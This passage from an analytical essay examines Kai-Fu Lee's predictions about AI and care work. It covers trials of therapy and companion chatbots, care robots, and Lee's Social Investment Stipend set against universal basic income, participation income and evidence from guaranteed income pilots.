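The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it shows only that Therabot is better than no treatment. Part of that 51 percent could reflect recovery that would have happened anyway, and Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. Human staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 unsuitable replies, about one intervention for every four users. Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, with several further trials finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot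 Trial* (2026).

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, students in one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, those in another chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and those in a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and left students in a better mood than journaling did, but it eased their loneliness no more than journaling.

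The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that the students needed to give support as well as receive it. If she is right, Lee's definition of empathy leaves out something important. A person can feel understood and cared for and still be lonely because nobody needs anything from them.

Students have plenty of people around them, so the result may not hold for isolated old people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 review, pools three trials that measured loneliness in a total of 190 participants. The chatbots and robots had no statistically significant effect, but the margin of error was wide enough to include both a large benefit and serious harm. This evidence does not yet show whether AI companions help the people most likely to be given one instead of a human visitor.

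### Care that requires a body

Most of these experiments used text, and many lasted only minutes and involved strangers. A chatbot cannot sit beside someone or hold their hand. The results therefore apply most to counselors and least to the home care nurses on Lee's list of safe professions, whose patients need washing, lifting and feeding.

Lee's claim about dexterity has held up well. In November 2026, Ifeng's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* ("Care robot lifts an 'old person' into a wheelchair by itself for the first time") described AIREC, a robot built by Waseda University and partners in Edinburgh and Abu Dhabi. In a laboratory, AIREC moved a 15-kilogram dummy from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. The researchers had loosely fastened the dummy's wrists and knees to make it easier to control. AIREC's shoulders are too weak to lift a person of about 50 kilograms or more.

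AIREC had practiced in simulation and then replayed the movement it had learned, without adjusting to what the dummy did. A frightened patient who grabs the bed rail or a wriggling infant would be much harder to handle. Progress has also been slow, since a Japanese robot called RIBA-II had already lifted a patient in a demonstration in 2011. The demand is clear. Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day, and some estimates put the country's shortage of these workers at 590,000 by 2040.

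Robots have entered nursing homes more easily as companions. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that robots at one home in Shenzhen play Chinese chess, lead tai chi and recite poetry. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (June 2026) still called helpful, lifelike home robots "mostly a pipe dream".

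In the essay, Lee places his hopes in love and mentions dexterity briefly, as an analogy. At present, though, the difficulty of lifting and washing a person probably protects more care jobs than love does, and better engineering could remove that protection even if people's feelings about machines stayed the same. Lee recommended open-ended manual work in August 2026, but he was looking only five to ten years ahead.

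### When the machine is worse but cheaper

Even a strong preference for human care might not save the jobs, because the person receiving care often does not choose who provides it. An insurer, a hospital or a school may decide instead.

The sociologist Allison Pugh interviewed and observed more than 100 workers, including therapists, doctors and teachers, for her book *The Last Human Job* (2024). She calls what they do "connective labor", the work of seeing another person and making them feel seen. This is close to Lee's definition of empathy, but Pugh treats it as something two people do together, which fits the loneliness experiment better.

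Pugh argues that employers are already eroding this work in their drive for efficiency. They give workers less time with each person, hand them scripts and make them record what they do. A therapist who has to follow a script has less chance to notice the person in front of her. Her job also becomes easier to automate, because the employer has already removed much of what a machine would do badly.

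A client may reasonably choose a worse service if it is much cheaper. Suppose a session with a counselor is worth $100 to her and costs $80, while a session with a chatbot is worth $40 and costs $1. She comes out $20 ahead with the counselor and $39 ahead with the chatbot. If an insurer is paying, the chatbot saves it $79 and the client bears the loss in quality.

Therabot's developers make a different case for automation. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, says that nothing can replace in-person care but that there are "nowhere near enough providers". According to Dartmouth, the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A chatbot doesn't take anyone's job if it treats someone who would otherwise get no help. Pugh is wary of this "better than nothing" argument, which depends on accepting the shortage of people as a given. A service designed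 for people without a therapist could also become the standard offer for people who used to have one. Pugh's interviews show how employers are reshaping the work, but not how many will automate it.

### Lee's new list of safe abilities

Of the abilities Lee considered safe in 2018, he still treats only sociability as entirely safe. He now puts strategy and brainstorming among the tasks most at risk, though in August he still counted taste and vision, which are part of creativity, among the strengths that AI lacks. These views are compatible if AI can produce ideas but people are better at judging which are worth pursuing, but Lee would then need to explain why machines won't learn to do that too.

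Once strategy was no longer safe from AI, chief executives needed another reason why it could not replace them. In December, as Ganglani reports, Lee said that AI has a "fatal flaw" because it "can't take accountability". Unplugging a machine does not punish it, so a company needs a person who directs the AI and answers to the board and shareholders. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to few people. In the same interview, Lee imagined a company adding 10,000 AI workers, and such a company would not need 10,000 people to answer for them.

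For most other people, Lee now recommends work built on trust. His examples in August were nurses, teachers, tour guides, and people who sell real estate or deal with large clients. According to Eastmoney, he expects people to feel for a long time that such work should happen face to face. This argument rests on what people want, so better AI does not automatically refute it.

Some of Lee's examples are stronger than others. A patient who cannot get out of bed needs someone in the room, but a house buyer may mainly want honest information and could come to trust a machine that earns no commission. Lee also treats people's preference for a human as more stable than it has been in experiments. Shi and colleagues found that five minutes with AI made even people who had asked for a human more likely to choose AI the next time.

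## Paying people to care: the social investment stipend

Lee accepts that people may need some form of guaranteed income, but he thinks it would not be enough. He calls universal basic income an "economic painkiller" because it would cover the needs of people who lose their jobs without giving them anything to be proud of. He writes that most of us have learned to measure our worth by our work, and that people who watch machines outdo them at skills they spent a lifetime mastering will feel futile and obsolete, even if they receive a monthly payment.

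In his separate article on UBI, Lee adds a practical argument. He thinks Silicon Valley's leaders imagine themselves receiving the money. An entrepreneur with skills and contacts might turn a modest income into a company. But a truck driver who has already lost a factory job cannot predict which occupations will last, so he will probably move to another job that machines soon take over. This is a weak argument for the stipend, since the driver would face the same uncertainty when choosing a training course.

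Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, shares Lee's suspicion that technologists find UBI convenient, but draws a different conclusion. Liu argues that their talk of UBI makes automation seem inevitable, so companies keep deciding what to automate while the state pays for the damage. Liu wants workers to have a say in those decisions through unions and employee ownership. Lee's stipend is open to the same criticism, because it also starts after the jobs have gone. Governments and courts can act sooner. According to Guatri, in *The Robot Helps, But It's Not the Same as Someone Staying*, a court in Hangzhou ruled in May 2026 that companies could not dismiss workers solely because AI had cut labor costs.

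Some technologists now want more than a basic payment. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed giving people a share of the productivity AI generates, and that Musk wants a government-funded "Universal High Income". Lee's objection about purpose applies to both ideas, because a larger payment still does not give people anything to do.

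### What the government would pay for

Lee's Social Investment Stipend would be "a respectable government salary" for three kinds of activity, paid out of the wealth AI creates:

- Care work, such as raising or home schooling young children, helping aging parents, or supporting a friend with a disability.
- Community service, such as leading after-school programs, guiding tours in parks, or recording old people's memories.
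- Education, from professional training to classes that turn a hobby into a career.

Recipients would have to contribute something, though Lee promises enough options to suit every worker whom AI displaces. Lee means this requirement to convey that people's collective effort made this abundance possible, and that they should use it to recommit themselves to one another.

In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, Santens, who campaigns for UBI, starts from a similar premise and reaches the opposite conclusion, though he is answering a newspaper columnist rather than Lee. He sees UBI as a dividend on something the public already partly owns, because AI depends on publicly funded research and on data that billions of people produced without pay. On this view, Lee's stipend would require people to earn money that already belongs to them.

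The social policy professor Heikki Hiilamo gives the best reply on Lee's side in *Participation Income Outperforms Basic Income as a Future Social Security Model*. He argues that a welfare state survives only while people trust one another to give something back, and that taxpayers may stop supporting it if they see others taking without contributing. Evidence could help show whether taxpayers would react this way, but it can't settle whether people owe anything in return for a share of AI's wealth.

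Lee admits that his proposal leaves "many difficult questions". He does not specify an amount, name a tax to fund it, or say who would check that recipients do what they promise. He is also unclear about who could apply, first offering the stipend to anyone who devotes time to these activities, but then describing the choices open to displaced workers. A mother who left her job years ago to raise a disabled child would qualify under the first description and perhaps not under the second.

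### Who decides what counts as care

The British economist Anthony Atkinson (1996) had proposed something similar in *The Case for a Participation Income*. (Robert D. Atkinson, who attacked Lee's forecasts about jobs, is a different person.) Anthony Atkinson wanted to pay a basic income on condition that recipients contributed to society, for example through care, approved volunteering or study. He wanted to reduce dependence on means-tested benefits and thought voters would be reluctant to support an unconditional payment. Lee, who does not mention him in the essay, values the condition for its own sake.

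Atkinson's conditions were also much looser and would have excluded few people. Employees, the self-employed, and people who were ill, disabled or looking for work would all have qualified. Lee's stipend is a salary for people without an ordinary job, so they have more reason to exaggerate what they do, and the government has more reason to check.

De Wispelaere and Stirton argue in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007) that nobody could run even Atkinson's scheme well. Officials would first need a rule for which activities qualify. Requiring ten hours a week of listed activities would be easy to understand, but it would miss some useful work and encourage people to set up sham charities. Paying for any "socially valued activity" would leave individual caseworkers to decide what society values. A detailed list of everything that qualifies would be enormously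 long and still incomplete.

Officials would have to check that people paid to provide care were providing it. Employers have payroll records and colleges have enrollment records, but there is no reliable record of who looks after whom at home. The government would have to inspect people's homes or take their word for it.

De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a government has three bad options. If it checks people's activities loosely, the scheme effectively becomes UBI. If it pays only for activities that are easy to verify, the scheme becomes workfare, in which people have to work or train for a job to receive benefits. If it checks a broad range of activities strictly, the checks would be expensive and intrusive.

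Lee's examples include some of the hardest cases. Helping a friend with a mental disability may leave no record, and paying people to turn hobbies into careers would encourage colleges to invent easy courses. People's circumstances also change quickly. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes Ms. Weeks, a California woman who received about $1,300 a month for a year from a pilot program partly funded by Google. She was raising a toddler and attending community college, and within three months she had also taken in her mother and sister after a death in the family. She would probably have qualified for Lee's stipend, but would have had to prove it while managing all of this.

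Mistakes could be costly for people like her. De Wispelaere and Stirton note that in the main US cash welfare program for families, most penalties were for missed appointments or badly completed forms, and some people lost their entire grant. Lee wants the stipend to give people dignity, but that kind of enforcement would demean them.

To limit the harm, Hiilamo suggests that the government first guarantee low-income people a minimum income, then pay a participation income on top of it for activities that claimants help to choose. Someone who failed a check would lose the extra money but keep the minimum income. Lee's UBI article points in the same direction, since he makes guaranteed subsistence the first priority and also suggests paying volunteers. Officials would still have to decide who deserved the extra payment, but their mistakes would do less harm.

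Pérez‐Muñoz, in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, gives a reason to accept some of this trouble. He argues that a participation income would meet unmet social needs better than relying on what UBI recipients choose to do. If a town has too few people to visit its housebound residents, the government can recruit more by making payment conditional on those visits. Lee's stipend would do this only if the government favored the activities in shortest supply, which would narrow the free choice Lee promises.

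### An illustration of the cost

Lee gives no figures, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the US government paid 10 million people $30,000 a year, the stipend would cost $300 billion a year. A UBI of $12,000 a year for about 260 million adults would cost about $3.1 trillion, roughly ten times as much, before taxes recovered any of it.

Santens objects to totals like the second one because if an engineer receives $12,000 and her taxes rise by $12,000, paying her has cost the government nothing. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach for a more generous UBI of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child. They put its net cost at about $605 billion to $649 billion a year, a little over 2 percent of GDP, assuming that taxes steadily recover more of the payment as incomes rise.

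At $30,000 each, Lee's stipend would cost that much if 20 to 22 million people, about 8 percent of adults, claimed it. The government would also recover some of this if it taxed the stipend as income. But Lee's list includes raising young children, so more than 22 million people could easily claim it. The stipend would be much cheaper than UBI only if the government turned away many people who already do the work Lee wants to reward.

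### Would people work less?

Brane Space's *Social Investment Stipend or UBI* (2018), a blog post responding to the essay eleven days after it appeared, calls Lee's plan "much more practical" because it relies on familiar kinds of service and does not promise a burst of creativity from people who have lost their jobs. The blogger describes the contribution as a "small volitional aspect", which is a generous reading, since Lee requires it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI who had read Lee's book, also welcomed the proposal as a concrete way to share AI's gains fairly.

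The blogger still defends UBI against the economist Edward Glaeser, who warned that people who receive money will work less. "So what?" the blogger replies, since UBI is meant to keep people fed and housed. Lee does not make Glaeser's argument in the essay. Widerquist, in *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, thinks UBI's supporters should refuse to argue about working hours at all. Once they accept that poor people ought to work as much as possible, he says, critics can treat any drop in hours as a failure.

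Hours matter to Lee's proposal for a different reason. If people who receive unconditional cash already use their free time to look after one another, the stipend doesn't need to require it.

The best US evidence comes from a trial that Altman helped to fund. When he proposed it in 2016, he wondered whether people with free money would play video games or create new things, according to CBS News. In the trial, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in two states received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labor market by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and so did their partners.

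Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even a small average change in time spent on childcare, and they found no significant effect on how many people earned degrees. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

Some recipients did what Lee hopes for, though the averages don't show it. *Key Findings*, from OpenResearch, which ran the study, describes a mother, Bethany, who quit her job to home school three children, two of whom had recently been diagnosed with autism and ADHD. A father, Nathan, halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son. Single parents cut their work by 2.8 hours a week, compared with 1.3 hours for recipients as a whole, though the result for single parents could be chance because the researchers tested many groups. But another recipient, Shawn, who had been working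 72 hours a week, took a break and mostly played a game.

The trial gives Lee some support, because unconditional cash did not increase care on average. But the recipients had not lost their jobs to machines, and they knew the money would stop after three years. If a man uses the money to rest after working 72-hour weeks, that is hardly an argument against giving it to him. The trial also cannot show whether Lee's condition would lead to more care or just more claims of care, because nobody in it received money for caring.

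More recent evidence also suggests a modest fall in paid work. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed 30 randomized US pilots that reported effects on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest pilots they lowered it by 3.2 points. The large pilots deserve more weight. Half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and dropout averaged 37 percent in the pilots where Corinth and Mayhew could determine it.

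Corinth and Mayhew also found that some studies counted unpaid carers at home as employed. They consider this unconventional and tried to use a standard definition. Lee would presumably prefer to count these carers as employed, since his stipend would make their care a paid occupation.

### Care workers' pay

The "desperate fellow workers" Lee expects could hold down wages even in home care, which he considers safe from automation. Former cashiers can learn to wash patients even if robots can't, and if thousands of them apply, agencies can fill their vacancies without raising pay.

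Home care jobs in the United States are already plentiful but poorly paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of home health and personal care aides at about $34,900 a year in May 2024, and projected that their number would grow by 17 percent from 2024 to 2034. Employers who need so many more workers would normally have to offer higher wages, but a large supply of people who can't find other work would weaken that pressure.

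Guatri cites official estimates that China may be short of up to 10 million workers to care for the elderly by 2030. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, asked Guatri whether such shortages exist because employers do not offer decent wages or job security. If so, displaced workers could end the shortage by accepting conditions that others refuse, and the pay would stay low.

A stipend could raise care workers' wages by giving them an alternative. Suppose an aide who earns $34,900 could receive $30,000 for looking after her own mother. Her employer would be offering her only $4,900 more to look after strangers, and might have to raise her pay to keep her. Some displaced workers would also take the stipend instead of competing for care jobs. Widerquist makes a similar case for UBI, arguing that employers have to improve bad jobs when people can afford to refuse them. He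 admits that pilots cannot measure this effect, because it depends on how millions of workers and employers respond to one another.

But the stipend could also push wages down. A daughter who receives it may no longer hire an aide for her father. A charity could replace the paid staff of its after-school program with stipend recipients, who would cost it nothing. People who use the stipend to train as nurses would add to the supply of nurses.

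The overall effect would depend on rules Lee does not give. A stipend for looking after relatives would reduce both the demand for aides and the number of people looking for that work, so wages could move either way. If care agencies could use stipend recipients as free staff, wages would almost certainly fall. The government would also have to decide whether paid aides could claim the stipend. If they couldn't, people would be paid to look after their own parents, but the program would do nothing for aides who look after other people's parents. If Lee's main aim is to reward care, using public money to raise existing care workers' wages would be simpler, and their employers already keep records of the work.

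### Taxing AI's winners

In December 2026, Ganglani reports, Lee called for a tax on AI-generated wealth, with the proceeds going to workers who lose their jobs to the technology. He thought the sums would add up in most countries. Ganglani mentions no requirement that the workers do anything in return, so the proposal may be closer to the economic painkiller Lee once criticized than to his stipend.

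Displacement is also a difficult basis for a payment. A taxi driver who loses a third of his fares to driverless cars still has a job, and a graduate no company hires never had one to lose. Parents and other unpaid carers whom no machine has replaced would get nothing, although in 2018 Lee wanted society to honor the work they do.

Lee sees a larger problem for poor countries, which "probably will not have the AI tycoons to tax". Unconditional cash has a good record there. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, describes an analysis of 115 studies covering 72 cash programs in low- and middle-income countries. The payments increased food consumption, school enrollment and the amount people worked. But a government would need more money to expand such a program as AI displaced its workers. Taxes on tycoons in California or Beijing would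 help a laid-off call center worker in Manila only if the United States or China sent some of the revenue abroad, and Ganglani reports no proposal from Lee for that.
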